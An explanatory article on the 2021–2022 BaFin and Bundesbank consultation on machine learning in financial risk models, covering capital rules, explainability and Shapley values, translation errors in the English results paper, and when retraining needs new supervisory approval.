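# The BaFin and Bundesbank consultation on machine learning in risk models (2021–2022)

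## What the two authorities proposed and where the industry agreed

Banks and insurers must hold capital, funds from their owners that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risks they take. Many large firms measure those risks with their own statistical models. They can also build such models with machine learning, in which the modeller specifies less of the relationship between input and output in advance and lets an algorithm work it out from data. In July 2021 Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin (Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht), and its central bank, the Deutsche Bundesbank, published a consultation paper, *Machine learning in risk models* (2021), with 17 questions for the industry about how to supervise these models. They published a summary of the answers under the same title in February 2022. The authorities and the industry agreed on much, above all that the existing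 rules were sufficient. They did not settle how far a model must be explainable, or when a retrained model needs fresh approval.

### Why some models need approval

The rules for banks and those for insurers are both divided into "pillars". Pillar 1 sets the minimum capital a firm must hold. The firm can calculate that minimum with a standard formula or, if supervisors approve, with its own "internal model". Pillar 2 covers the firm's own risk management. Supervisors inspect the models a firm uses for this, but the firm doesn't need their approval before using one.

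Under Pillar 1, a bank that uses its own model for credit risk follows the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. In the simpler version, according to the Bundesbank's *Internal Ratings-Based Approach*, the bank estimates only the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower fails to pay within one year. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates other quantities, such as its loss if the borrower defaults.

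Suppose a bank lends a company €1 million and must hold capital of at least 8 percent of the loan's risk-weighted amount. At a risk weight of 100 percent, it needs €80,000 of capital. If the bank's own estimate of the company's probability of default (PD) lowers the weight to 50 percent, it needs only €40,000. A bank that underestimates its PDs therefore holds too little capital, and it profits from the error until the losses occur.

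BaFin (2020) gave several reasons why algorithms in general need no approval. No law provides for a general approval. An algorithm that works in one setting can produce unusable results in another, so approving the algorithm alone would mean little. Reviewing all algorithms would also take up supervisors' time, hold back innovation, and subject automated decisions to stricter standards than the same decisions made by people. Internal models are the exception because they directly affect a firm's resilience, and so potentially the stability of the financial system. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Financial Sector* (2020), the Bundesbank explained this exception by noting that a bank with an internal model departs from the standard rules and defines its own method for calculating its capital.

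According to the European Central Bank's *Capital and risks* (2018), internal models accounted for more than half of the capital requirements of the roughly 120 banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly. The ECB must approve these banks' use of internal models and any material changes to them. A reform loosened the timing for such changes from 1 October 2026, and a bank may now start using a materially changed credit risk model shortly after it files a complete application, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026).

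### The road to the consultation

BaFin first raised the subject in July 2018 with a report on big data and artificial intelligence. The Bundesbank published its discussion paper in November 2020. In June 2021 BaFin published principles for the use of algorithms in decision-making and announced, in *Big data and artificial intelligence* (2021), that a joint paper on Pillar 1 and Pillar 2 models would appear within weeks.

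The consultation paper came out on 15 July 2021. In the cover letter, *Konsultation 11/2021* (2021), BaFin's Dr Lotz called it a discussion paper, asked for answers by 30 September and promised a workshop with the industry. The paper was not binding, and the authorities wrote that the impetus for adopting machine learning had to come from the firms themselves. The results paper, dated 18 February 2022, reported opinions and was also not binding.

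BaFin and the Bundesbank also limited their focus to solvency, that is, whether a firm can absorb its losses. They set aside consumer protection and ethics as relatively minor in this context. The Bundesbank had explained the year before that its mandate covers risks to banks, and that ethical problems enter only indirectly, as a source of operational and business risk. On that view, a rating system that treated some borrowers unfairly would concern a solvency supervisor because it might lead to lawsuits or lost business, while the unfairness itself would be a matter for other authorities.

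### Characteristics in place of a definition

The central proposal was to leave machine learning undefined. This was a change, at least for the Bundesbank, which in 2020 had adopted an international definition of machine learning and advised banks to settle on a consistent definition of AI and track what fell under it. Eight months later, BaFin and the Bundesbank argued that the methods were too varied for a single definition and that no clear line separated them from traditional statistics. In *Machine learning in risk models*, a speech at a FinTech festival in 2022, the Bundesbank added the practical concern that a universal definition might stifle innovation or miss cases.

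The authorities instead offered a list of eleven characteristics, in three groups, that tend to be strong in machine learning. A supervisor checks which of these a particular model has and how pronounced they are, then adapts the inspection accordingly.

| Dimension | Characteristic | Pronounced when |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology and data basis | Hypothesis space | training can select from many, complex input-output relationships |
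| | Complexity of training | fitting takes very many calculations and has no unique solution |
| | Adaptivity | the model adjusts to new data often or almost continuously |
| | Data sources | the model links many sources, perhaps including artificial data |
| | Data types | the data include unstructured material |
| | Data volume | the model takes in a large number of variables |
| Use of the output | Importance in the model | the method is the core of the model and not a supporting part |
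| | Area of application | the results weigh heavily on the firm's risk situation |
| | Degree of automation | the results feed into largely automated processes |
| Outsourcing and IT | Outsourcing | a specialist provider supplies the method |
| | IT infrastructure | the method needs special high-performance systems |

The first group describes how complex a model is, and therefore how easily it could be wrong without anyone noticing, while the second describes how much damage an error could do. Outsourcing and IT are an odd inclusion, because the authorities listed them as typical of machine learning but then said they make no difference to the intensity of an inspection, since the general rules on IT and outsourcing already cover them.

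The hypothesis space is the set of all relationships between input and output that a method could select during training. Each of these relationships is called a hypothesis. The modeller determines the space by choosing the method and its settings, and training then selects the hypothesis that fits the data best by some measure.

### Two fictitious rating systems

To show the list at work, the authorities invented two rating systems, both of which estimate PD under the IRB approach.

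One is conventional. It uses a logistic regression with a small number of variables, all of them structured data, such as figures from a company's accounts. A logistic regression has the form

PD = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

where the x's are facts about the borrower and the b's are weights that training sets. With eight variables there are nine numbers to find. The space is small, and for ordinary data there is a single best fit. Anyone who knows b₁ can tell in which direction the first variable moves the PD, and how strongly.

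The other system uses a multilayered neural network, which passes the inputs through a chain of steps, each a weighted sum followed by a non-linear function. It takes in many variables, including unstructured data. Even a modest network with 200 inputs and two layers of 100 units has 30,301 parameters to set. No short formula describes what such a network does with a borrower's data, so people call it a black box. Training is also less predictable, because there are usually many good solutions and chance may decide which one the algorithm finds. Two training runs on similar data can therefore produce different solutions.

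The authorities said that the characteristics are typically stronger with a network, but some details of their example do not fit that pattern. The fictitious bank rarely retrains the network, so adaptivity is low. It combines the network's results with those of conventional models to produce a PD, so the network is one component among several. Both systems also have the same area of application, since both help to determine required capital. Classifying each system only as machine learning or not would separate the two but miss most of these details.

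The consultation paper's annex gives a real example that makes machine learning even harder to separate from conventional methods. To calculate the capital it needs, an insurer has to know how its own funds would change if markets, credit losses, insurance claims and operational failures all changed together. Some insurance groups approximate the answer with a polynomial, a type of model supervisors had already known for years. An algorithm adds or removes one term at a time, judges each step by a statistical criterion, and refits the whole function by regression. BaFin and the Bundesbank described these rounds as a kind of training cycle and noted that they can take as much computing power as training a neural network.

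The hypothesis space of these polynomial models is usually smaller than a neural network's, so the black box problem occurs less often or not at all. But an independent validator may still be unable to follow the calculation step by step and may have to compare the model's results with data left out of the fitting. This is what the authorities meant by a continuum, and it is the best argument for their approach, because a definition of machine learning that covered neural networks would either exclude polynomial models with some of the same weaknesses or include models that nobody had thought of as machine learning.

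### What the industry answered

The consultation drew responses from the central associations of the banking and insurance industries, individual banks and insurers, consultancies, and technology companies. BaFin and the Bundesbank's results paper, *Machine learning in risk models*, does not name the respondents or say how many there were. This makes its references to "most responses" and "in some cases" hard to weigh, particularly because an association with hundreds of members may count as one response.

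Firms were already using machine learning to detect money laundering and fraud, analyse loans, price products and support sales, but they hardly used it in Pillar 1. One respondent knew of no neural network or other machine learning method in official calculations of risk capital. Another used such methods only as challenger models, which test the official model but do not set capital. Some respondents still thought the methods were highly promising for Pillar 1.

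The authorities reported broad consensus on the proposal. Respondents did not want an explicit definition of machine learning and liked the focus on concrete uses. They largely agreed that the existing rules, which are technology-neutral (they apply to any method), were sufficient for machine learning. Banks found the European Banking Authority's existing guidelines on automated lending decisions appropriate and had no objection to applying them to other Pillar 2 models. Respondents agreed unanimously that data must be as representative as possible whatever the method, and that machine learning therefore creates no new data requirement.

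One respondent quoted in the annex asked whether the data behind such methods are suited to extrapolating to the scenarios that matter for capital. The concern is serious because capital is there to cover rare and extreme losses, of which the data contain few examples.

The agreement on the rules also deserves some caution. So few machine learning models existed under Pillar 1 that most respondents were judging rules they had not yet tried to satisfy with one. *Machine learning in risk models* (2022), BaFin's article on the results, reports only that participants saw no need to reform the law "at least at the fundamental level".

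### The banks' response in full

The authorities did not publish individual responses, but one of the most important is available. The German Banking Industry Committee (Die Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft), the joint body of the country's national banking associations, answered the consultation's questionnaire, *Maschinelles Lernen in Risikomodellen*. Its response broadly supports the summary but is more critical than the summary suggests.

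The committee wrote that a broad definition of machine learning, oriented towards applications and taking its characteristics into account, would be desirable. In the next sentence, it wrote that a strict definition would not be helpful. The results paper quotes only the second of these sentences, so it leaves out that the committee wanted a definition.

The committee also denied that the characteristics are specific to machine learning. It accepted that they matter when a bank develops or uses a model, but argued that the mathematics and data are not necessarily more complex than in traditional methods, and that how often a model changes depends on its purpose. It later made much the same argument to the European Banking Authority in *GBIC comments on machine learning for IRB Models*. The objection weakens the authorities' proposal less than it might seem to, because the authorities concede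 in their own annex that conventional models can share these traits, and an inspection fitted to a model's complexity works whether or not complexity is unique to machine learning. If anything, the committee's argument implies that a very complex conventional model should get the same scrutiny as a neural network.

The ECB's guide to internal models sets out in detail how the ECB expects banks to develop, monitor and validate them. The ECB describes the guide as the backbone of its model supervision, though not as an addition to the law. The committee warned that the guide might rule out some machine learning methods, because not all of them yield every quality measure the ECB expects, but it gave no example of a method that would fail. If the committee is right, a requirement with neutral wording can still favour older methods in practice.

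The English version of the results paper changes the meaning of one of the committee's sentences. The committee wrote that current inspection and application practice demands a degree of traceability and measurability "die nicht geboten scheint" (that does not seem warranted). *Maschinelles Lernen in Risikomodellen* (2022), the German results paper, reproduces this word for word. In the English version, the required degree of transparency and measurability "does not appear to be available".

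The confusion probably comes from the word "geboten", which is the past participle of both "bieten" (to offer) and "gebieten" (to demand or call for), according to the learnfeliz entry for *geboten*. The first meaning can suggest "available", but the second is the usual one in a phrase like this. Larousse, under *gebieten*, translates "Vorsicht ist geboten" as "caution is called for". The committee's sentence therefore means that supervisors demand more traceability than seems called for.

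The rest of the evidence supports the same reading. Directly after the sentence, the committee praised BaFin's guidance on money laundering for the way it asks firms to describe their data-processing systems, and suggested using that approach here. The suggestion makes little sense as an admission that the current standard could not be met, but it does make sense as a proposal for a more suitable one. The main text of the results paper, in both languages, also reports that some respondents were critical of the requirements on comprehensibility and measurability.

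The English version contains other translation errors. The German text says that outsourcing and IT have their own supervisory framework, independent of machine learning, while the English text says that they should not have one. In a reply that raised concerns about extrapolation, "strongly data-driven" methods became methods "subject to strict data protection". The objection that some listed characteristics are not specific to machine learning reads in English like suggestions for further characteristics.

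For a reader who has only the English, the mistake about "geboten" matters most, because it reverses the meaning of the complaint. The banks were saying that the required transparency is not called for, and so that the standard itself is too strict. The English says that the transparency is not available, which could mean that the standard is sound and machine learning fails to meet it. In the same set of answers, the committee also wrote that supervisory practice generally needs no adjustment for machine learning, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint. Perhaps it meant that supervisors should treat the new methods like established ones and ask for less traceability from both. Either way, the committee objected to how supervisors apply the rules, and the broad agreement that the rules themselves suffice did not address that objection.

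## How far a model must be explainable, and how it is validated

The Banking Industry Committee's complaint about traceability concerns one of the two subjects on which BaFin and the Bundesbank found a broad range of opinion. The authorities had asked for models whose behaviour makes sense as a whole, not models that people can follow in every detail. They also wanted a good reason for choosing a model that is hard to follow.

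### From a large hypothesis space to a black box

BaFin and the Bundesbank started from the observation that the larger a model's hypothesis space (the set of relationships it could learn), the harder it is to describe the relationship it has learned. Modellers, users, validators and supervisors then see less of how a result comes about and find it harder to check, and the model's intended users may not accept it.

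The larger worry is that errors can go unnoticed. A learning algorithm reproduces the patterns in its data, including accidental ones that do not hold for new data, a fault known as overfitting. Suppose that many of the defaulted companies in a bank's training data happened to have opened their accounts in March. In a logistic regression, the modeller would see a large weight on the month and remove that variable, but a neural network could spread the same pattern over thousands of parameters while its results on the training data looked excellent.

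The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, raised this concern in 2001, two decades before the consultation. It warned that if a bank's own staff do not understand a black box well, it gives no confidence in the bank's ratings or estimated probabilities of default, according to *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025).

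BaFin and the Bundesbank described the loss of transparency in black-box models as a trade-off for better performance, and said that a gain such as more accurate prediction can fully justify it. But the modeller has to show that it does, and the bank may have to weigh the gain against a greater risk that the model is wrong. How much opacity is acceptable also depends on what the model is for and how the bank's risk management treats it. On this reasoning, a network used only to challenge the official model could be more opaque than one used to set capital.

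The authorities mainly concluded that explainable and plausible behaviour becomes more important than understanding every detail. A validator cannot make sense of a network's parameters one by one, but can raise a borrower's debt, leave the other inputs unchanged and check that the PD goes up. Similarly, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call a model "interpretable" if people can understand its inner workings, and "explainable" if they can say why it produced a particular output.

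Joachim Wuermeling, then a member of the Bundesbank's executive board, defended the same position in May 2022 in a speech at the BaFin and Bundesbank FinTech festival. He wanted supervisors to ask whether there is a logical relationship between input and output, and whether the model behaves as expected in cases that people can check. He said the answer would often be a "grey box", a compromise between explainability and performance, but did not specify how much opacity would be acceptable.

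One weakness of plausibility as a standard is that people find plausible what they already believe. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which the Dutch central bank and markets authority noted that the IRB rules require plausible and intuitive results, whereas AI sometimes produces unintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates. A validator who rejected every surprising relationship would lose much of the benefit of machine learning. But a relationship may fit the training data only because of overfitting, so the validator needs evidence from outside that data to judge whether it is real.

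### Testing the data and the results

The authorities expected banks to work harder on data quality, and to keep doing so while the model is in use. Wuermeling illustrated the problem with a Scottish football club whose automatic camera kept filming an assistant referee because the system mistook his head for the ball. BaFin and the Bundesbank also wanted training data to be free of systematic bias in the relationships the model is supposed to learn. For example, a model trained only on years of economic growth may learn that heavy debt is rarely dangerous.

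The tests they listed catch different errors:

- An out-of-sample test applies the model to borrowers left out of the training. If it separates defaulters from other borrowers much less well than before, it has probably overfitted.
- Backtesting compares predictions with what happened later. If a bank gives 1,000 borrowers a PD of 2 percent, it should expect about 20 defaults within a year, and 45 would be a warning.
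- Artificial or extreme scenarios show how the model behaves where there are few real data.
- A comparison with a traditional model shows the validator where the two disagree and therefore where to look more closely.

An out-of-sample test alone would not expose the bias from the growth years if the borrowers held out for testing came from the same years. In its discussion paper on the IRB approach, the European Banking Authority (EBA) therefore also expected out-of-time tests, which use data from a different period. According to the EBA's follow-up report, *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), the industry confirmed that overfitting was a key challenge. One respondent pointed to portfolios with few defaults, since machine learning often needs larger datasets for training and testing.

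BaFin and the Bundesbank wanted validation methods tailored to the structure of the model. Fritz-Morgenthal, Hein and Papenbrock (2022), in *Financial Risk Management and Explainable, Trustworthy, Responsible AI*, argued that the choice of tests should depend only on the problem and the use of the results, because a validator who starts from the model's properties may overlook unknown weaknesses of the method. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because every PD model has to rank borrowers correctly and get the level of defaults right, and Fritz-Morgenthal et al. accept that checking this takes more work for a neural network than for a scorecard.

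BaFin and the Bundesbank quoted one respondent to the consultation who warned that the ability to use raw data, together with the push to automate, could lead institutions to include variables without checking whether they mean anything for the problem. Insurers reported that regulation limits the data they can use, for instance by making them focus on a small number of singular events.

### What a Shapley value shows

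The authorities' list of validation tools also included explainable AI (XAI), techniques that describe how a complex model behaves. Global techniques describe the model as a whole, while local ones describe a single result, such as one company's PD. BaFin and the Bundesbank called XAI highly promising but warned that these techniques are themselves models, with their own assumptions and weaknesses, and that many were still being tested. They also raised practical questions, such as when to use which technique and how many individual cases a bank should explain.

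The best-known local technique is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It divides the difference between one borrower's PD and the average PD among the model's inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among the players who produced it.

The figures in this illustration are invented. A bank's model produces an average PD of 2 percent. For one company, the estimate is 3 percent if only its debt is known, 2.5 percent if only its overdrafts are known, and 5 percent with both. What each input adds depends on which comes first, so the method takes the average of the two orders:

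| Order | Debt adds (percentage points) | Overdrafts add (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Overdrafts first | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.75 | 1.25 |

The two values add up to 3 points, the gap between 2 and 5 percent. A validator learns that both inputs raise this company's PD and that debt contributes more. If frequent overdrafts had lowered the PD, the validator would have had reason to look for an error.

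The Shapley values do not show how the inputs work together. Separately, debt adds 1 point and overdrafts add 0.5, so half of the increase comes from the combination, and the method splits that half equally between the two inputs. A second model might estimate 3.75 percent from debt alone, 3.25 percent from overdrafts alone and 5 percent from both. The combination adds no extra risk in that model, yet the Shapley values are again 1.75 and 1.25. The values also do not prove that 5 percent is the right PD, or that the company would be safer if it repaid its debt. The debt may only accompany something that is not among the model's inputs, such as the loss of a major customer.

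The calculation also requires an assumption about what an unknown input means. The software usually fills the gap with values from other borrowers, and when inputs are related, there is more than one way to do this. The number of combinations to evaluate grows from four with two inputs to 2²⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) with 200, so the software has to use approximations or shortcuts that depend on the type of model.

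### The industry's replies and the clockwork

BaFin and the Bundesbank reported that replies on explainable AI (XAI) ranged from "XAI solves the black box problem" to "XAI does not fundamentally offer a way out of the black box dilemma". None of the replies printed in the annex makes a claim as strong as the first. The most favourable call XAI suitable for improving the interpretation of models or recommend using it regularly, and one warns against trusting its output too readily. Respondents thought it too early for supervisory standards because the techniques were still developing quickly.

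Respondents also disagreed about whether black boxes are acceptable. One saw no problem with them as long as the output is stable and verifiable over time and the bank has sufficiently tested one-off effects. Another wrote that banks should never use a pure black box without at least a basic level of explainability, especially for risk models. Most held that only the final output needs explaining, not every intermediate step, which is close to the authorities' own position.

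The Banking Industry Committee gave the most developed argument in its reply to BaFin and the Bundesbank, which objected to the "black box dogma". It wrote that one can usually describe the relationship behind a model's decision mathematically, though the description may be very long. It preferred to compare such a model to a complex clockwork, in which an observer can see which cog touches which but cannot readily understand how the whole mechanism works.

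The committee then argued that XAI cannot supply sufficient explanations, because the models generally capture which facts are associated with default rather than what causes it. But XAI can test necessary conditions. If a sound model must respond to debt in a certain way and a bank's model does not, the bank can reject it. In this sense, the committee accepted that XAI offers a way to address the black-box problem.

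The Shapley example supports the first half of this argument on broader grounds than the committee gave. The two invented models have the same Shapley values but treat the combination of debt and overdrafts differently, so the values don't fully explain what a model does, let alone what causes default. The committee was less accurate when it wrote that all XAI methods train a simplified model on a complex one. LIME does fit a simple model, using slightly altered copies of a single case, but the Shapley calculation above needs no second model.

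The second half of the argument depends on how reliable the explanations are. If a strange explanation can come from the XAI technique rather than the model, a bank might reject a sound model or approve a faulty one.

### How reliable the explanations are

Shapley values are the tool that banks name most often. The EBA put their share at 40 percent, ahead of enhanced reporting and documentation (28 percent), graphical tools (20 percent) and sensitivity analysis (8 percent). It described these as shares of its 14 respondents, which cannot be right because 40 percent of 14 is 5.6. The figures would fit 25 mentions exactly (ten, seven, five and two, with one left over), so they are probably shares of all the tools that respondents mentioned. In that case, as many as ten of the 14 may have named Shapley values. Eight of the responses came from associations, and some responses described plans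 rather than current use, so the figures are weak evidence of how many banks use each tool.

Testing an explanation is difficult because nobody knows the true reasons behind a real model's output. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?*, avoided this problem by generating artificial credit data in which they had set the relationships. SHAP identified the relevant inputs better than permutation importance, a technique that shuffles one input among borrowers and measures how much less accurate the predictions become, but the explanations could vary significantly with the dataset and the model.

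*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025) tested whether the ranking of a model's most important inputs stays the same when the model is retrained. The study trained 100 models on the records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. The models differed only in the random numbers used in training, and they predicted default about equally well. The credit limit was the most important of the 79 inputs in 96 of the models. The ranking was also stable at the bottom, but one input in the middle took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Overall agreement between the rankings was 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a high average can hide large changes in the rank of a single input. The study used one dataset and one type of model, so the exact figures may not apply to a bank's own portfolio.

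One likely reason for such shifts is that related inputs can stand in for each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of related inputs can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. It also reports an experiment with 30 models and two groups of related inputs. The order of importance was unstable for 7 of 20 pairs of related inputs when both outcomes were equally common, and for all 20 when one outcome was five times as common as the other. The data were artificial, but defaults are usually much rarer than one in six, so the result suggests that importance rankings in PD models may also be unstable.

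The type of model also affects the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that gave the same yes-or-no answers on 24 datasets. In 35.4 percent of the comparisons, their SHAP rankings of the inputs differed substantially. The rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type, but agreed much less between different types, such as decision trees and linear models. Models that give the same yes-or-no answers can still differ in their PDs. Two models can both expect a borrower to repay but estimate PDs of 1 and 4 percent, a difference that matters a great deal for capital. A validator who compared the PDs would notice some of these disagreements without XAI.

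An explanation can change even when the model and the borrower stay the same. García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025), in *On Machine Learning models explainability in the banking sector*, found on real credit data that a borrower's SHAP values may change considerably with the rest of the portfolio. In the illustration above, if other borrowers became riskier and the average PD rose from 2 to 3 percent, the company's PD of 5 percent would be only 2 points above average instead of 3, so its debt and overdrafts would account for a smaller difference. This is awkward for a bank that has to give a customer reasons, but less serious for a validator, who can keep the comparison group fixed.

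Individual explanations are also a poor guide to the whole model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example in which people of almost the same age have SHAP values for age with opposite signs, and recommends looking at many values together. This matters for the German consultation because respondents thought that a bank could apply XAI after the fact only to a sample of cases, and a small sample from an unstable model could easily be misleading.

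On this evidence, the committee was right that XAI is more useful for finding possible problems in a model than for showing that it is sound. A validator who finds an implausible explanation should check whether it persists after retraining the model and with a different explanation technique before concluding that the model is at fault.

### Whether better performance costs explainability

The committee also told BaFin and the Bundesbank that it saw no trade-off between explainability and performance. It wrote that the real challenge was to match the complexity of the method to that of the problem. In its view, explainability comes from knowing the model's main drivers and how sensitive the model is to them, and this knowledge can help a bank improve the model. The committee is partly right, because removing accidental patterns from an overfitted model makes it both simpler and better at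 predicting.

As a general claim, though, the denial of a trade-off conflicts with the committee's other answers. In its next answer, the committee wrote that one has to decide how much remaining complexity to accept in a model, and called this a trade-off. Elsewhere it wrote that higher performance usually comes from more complex models and additional data. If so, a bank that has removed the useless complexity can simplify further only by giving up some accuracy. The loss may be tiny where a short formula predicts default nearly as well as the data allow, but the bank still has to choose. The results paper includes the denial but omits the answer that qualifies it.

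Most respondents wanted banks to examine the trade-off for each use. They added that XAI takes so much effort that only an extraordinarily good model would justify it, a point the committee's argument leaves out.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want regulators to openly recognise the trade-off between explainability and performance, although they cite a Canadian report's view that complex models do not always predict better. A supervisor could require developers to show how much a complex model improves on simpler ones in various scenarios. This would make the justification that BaFin and the Bundesbank asked for more concrete, since they did not say how large the benefit must be. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would go further and allow some models that fall slightly short of the explainability standard, if they perform significantly better and the bank adds safeguards such as frequent stability tests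 and human oversight.

For models that set capital, they suggest allowing complex methods only for certain risks, or only with a stricter output floor. The output floor is the lowest capital requirement that an internal model can produce. It would limit how much an undetected error could reduce the requirement, even if nobody could explain the model.

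## When a retrained model needs new approval

A validator's findings apply only to the version of the model the validator tested. If the bank then retrains the model on updated data, the findings and the supervisors' approval relate to a version the bank no longer uses. BaFin, the Bundesbank and the respondents agreed that they needed to discuss further how much a model can change before it needs new approval.

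### Why the line matters

Under Pillar 1, a firm must tell supervisors about any change to its approved model other than routine maintenance, and it needs their approval before making some changes. The ECB (2017) guide to changes in counterparty risk models explains that maintenance is exempt because the ECB's permission covers a model's methods, processes, controls, data collection and IT systems. A bank that keeps all of these the same and only uses newer data is still using what the ECB approved.

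If supervisors classify too many updates as model changes, banks keep using outdated models while they wait for approval. Classifying too many as maintenance can leave a bank setting its capital with a model that no supervisor has seen. BaFin and the Bundesbank conceded that the distinction had never been clear-cut and that firms and supervisors continually discussed it.

Adaptivity, the degree to which a model is designed to adjust to new data, makes the line harder to draw. When a bank refits a logistic regression once a year, it is clear when the old version ends and the new one begins. A model that adjusts almost continuously has no such moment, so its development and operation merge. An old result may also be hard to reproduce, because the version that produced it may have existed for only a few days. BaFin and the Bundesbank still called a clear line indispensable and wanted banks to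 justify thoroughly any need for high-frequency updating.

### The authorities' examples

The authorities did not define "model change" specifically for machine learning. They gave examples instead.

The simplest case is a change in procedure. If a bank uses a machine learning method for a task for the first time, or alters its processes to accommodate the method, supervisors can recognise and classify the change as they would with a traditional model. For example, they can see that a neural network has replaced a regression without comparing results.

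Retraining is harder to classify, and BaFin and the Bundesbank began with counterparty credit risk, where updating a model is generally maintenance. This is the risk that the other party to a financial contract, such as an interest rate swap, defaults before paying what it owes. That amount depends on future market prices, so the bank's model contains probability distributions for interest rates, exchange rates and other risk factors. The ECB's guide classes a quarterly recalibration of these distributions, which changes the numbers in their formulas, as maintenance. But if the bank replaces the formula in its interest rate model by switching from a log-normal to a normal distribution, the ECB wants to investigate.

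BaFin and the Bundesbank doubted that this reasoning carries over to machine learning. A counterparty risk model has a much smaller hypothesis space than a machine learning model, so recalibration cannot fundamentally change how its inputs relate to its outputs. Retraining a neural network can also change its structure, such as the number of layers. Even if the market has moved only a little, the retrained network may have learned such a different relationship that supervisors would have to treat it as a model change.

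Refitting a network does not change its number of layers, which is a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training. The number changes only if the bank also searches for better settings, so the example covers a broader kind of retraining than the word suggests. The layer count is also an imperfect sign of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Networks with different numbers of layers can give nearly the same PDs, and retraining with the same number can still change how the model treats many borrowers, because training may settle on a different solution each time.

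The authorities' last example is the addition of risk factors, which they would still consider a model change. They admitted that this criterion is hard to apply to complex datasets, especially unstructured ones. If a network takes companies' annual reports as input, for example, and the companies begin to discuss energy prices in them, the model may start to use a new risk factor even though nobody has added a variable.

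This example is also stricter than the ECB guide that the consultation paper cites. The ECB treats adding another energy price as maintenance if the model already simulates energy prices, and investigates only when the bank adds a new type of risk factor. The ECB (2026) kept both classifications in its June 2026 update.

### How small updates add up

BaFin and the Bundesbank worried about the combined effect of several retrainings, however supervisors classify each one. Within a short time, a model could change so much that its inputs affect its outputs with entirely different weights. The earlier explanations and validation might then no longer hold, even though no supervisor had evaluated the model again.

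The ECB's guide forbids banks to split one change into several smaller ones, but this rule does not clearly cover regular retraining. A bank that retrains its model every quarter responds each time to data that did not exist at the previous retraining, so it is not splitting up a change it had already planned. For credit risk models, the EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would have banks assess modifications of the same nature together.

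BaFin and the Bundesbank proposed to address much of the problem when supervisors first approve a model. Supervisors would also assess at that point how the bank intends to maintain the model, including its ongoing validation and its handling of changes. The bank's model change policy, which sets out how it classifies adjustments, would have to take account of the method's particular features. For a neural network, the policy might state whether the bank may alter the number of layers during retraining. The authorities thought XAI might help classify adjustments.

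After approval, supervisors would need to be able to trace routine maintenance so they notice promptly when many small changes add up to a significant one. The bank would also have to validate the model continuously, not just once a year. Its validators would have to show how each change to the model's structure affects the results, which demands more than checking only the latest version.

The authorities raised a practical problem with continuous validation but did not resolve it. If a model retrains constantly, it is unclear which version the validators should examine, because the bank may have replaced a version by the time they finish testing it. This is a good reason to ask banks to justify high-frequency retraining, since retraining less often gives validators a fixed version to test.

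### More freedom under Pillar 2

Banks use many machine learning methods under Pillar 2, where models need no approval. A bank can therefore retrain such a model without first determining whether retraining counts as a model change that supervisors must approve. But Germany's minimum requirements for banks' risk management (Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement, or MaRisk) still apply. BaFin and the Bundesbank also expected the bank to choose a training cycle that suits the model's use and to justify that choice. Frequent training keeps the data current but leaves less time to explain and validate each version.

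Since the consultation, BaFin has made these requirements more specific. The MaRisk amendment of June 2023 added a module on models, AT 4.3.5, according to Lippolt's *Baustelle Modellrisiko* (2025). PwC's *Anforderungen an Modelle und Auswirkungen auf das Modell-Risikomanagement* (2022) explained that BaFin's draft was meant to extend the EBA's guidelines on models for lending decisions to all models within the scope of MaRisk.

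### What the industry proposed

Respondents suggested several ways to decide when retraining counts as a model change under Pillar 1. In the most developed proposal, the Banking Industry Committee said supervisors should look at the whole learning process, meaning the procedure a bank uses to get from data to a finished model, rather than at individual parameters, settings or results. If the bank tries several types of model and chooses the best, that choice is part of the process too. Only a change to the process itself would count as a model change.

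The committee's proposal applied only if the bank had fully validated the learning process with all its settings and was constantly monitoring the model's performance. The English results paper quotes the proposal without these conditions, which makes it look much more permissive than it was.

With the conditions, the proposal resembles the authorities' own plan to assess the maintenance method at first approval. But the committee would trust a new version because the process behind it is sound, whereas BaFin and the Bundesbank feared that retraining could produce a version whose behaviour nobody had examined. Lin and Wang's credit card models support that fear, since the importance of some inputs varied widely between versions produced by the same training process.

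The committee pointed out that a bank can usually make its results reproducible by fixing the random numbers used in training. A supervisor can then repeat a training run and get the same model, but retraining on the next quarter's data may not produce a similar one.

The committee's argument about the need for retraining is stronger. It wrote that a good model can use recent data directly as an input. If unemployment is one of the inputs, for example, PDs can rise in a recession without any change to the model's weights. If a model needs frequent recalibration although nothing suggests that the underlying relationships have changed, the bank should check whether the model is temporarily overfitting to the latest data. The committee admitted that such overfitting is hard to tell from real change and wanted validators to make it a central concern.

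It also wanted to exclude changes to the IT architecture and to functions outside the machine learning component. That would be hard to reconcile with the ECB's view that its permission covers IT systems as well as methods.

Other respondents, whose proposals BaFin and the Bundesbank printed without names, wanted simpler rules:

- Some would exempt training altogether, including the tuning of hyperparameters, as part of regular recalibration.
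- One would treat a recalibration as maintenance if the model still meets certain quality standards.
- One asked whether supervisors should look at changes in the weights of the information used, not at changes in the risk factors. Replacing one input with another that carries very similar information would then not necessarily count.
- One wanted banks to avoid major jumps in the results and to be able to identify and justify any that occur.

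The proposal about weights comes closest to the authorities' description of a model that has moved far from the original. It would work well for a logistic regression, which has few weights to compare. In a neural network, thousands of weights can change while the PDs stay almost the same. A bank would therefore have to use XAI to measure the influence of each input, and such measures can be unstable.

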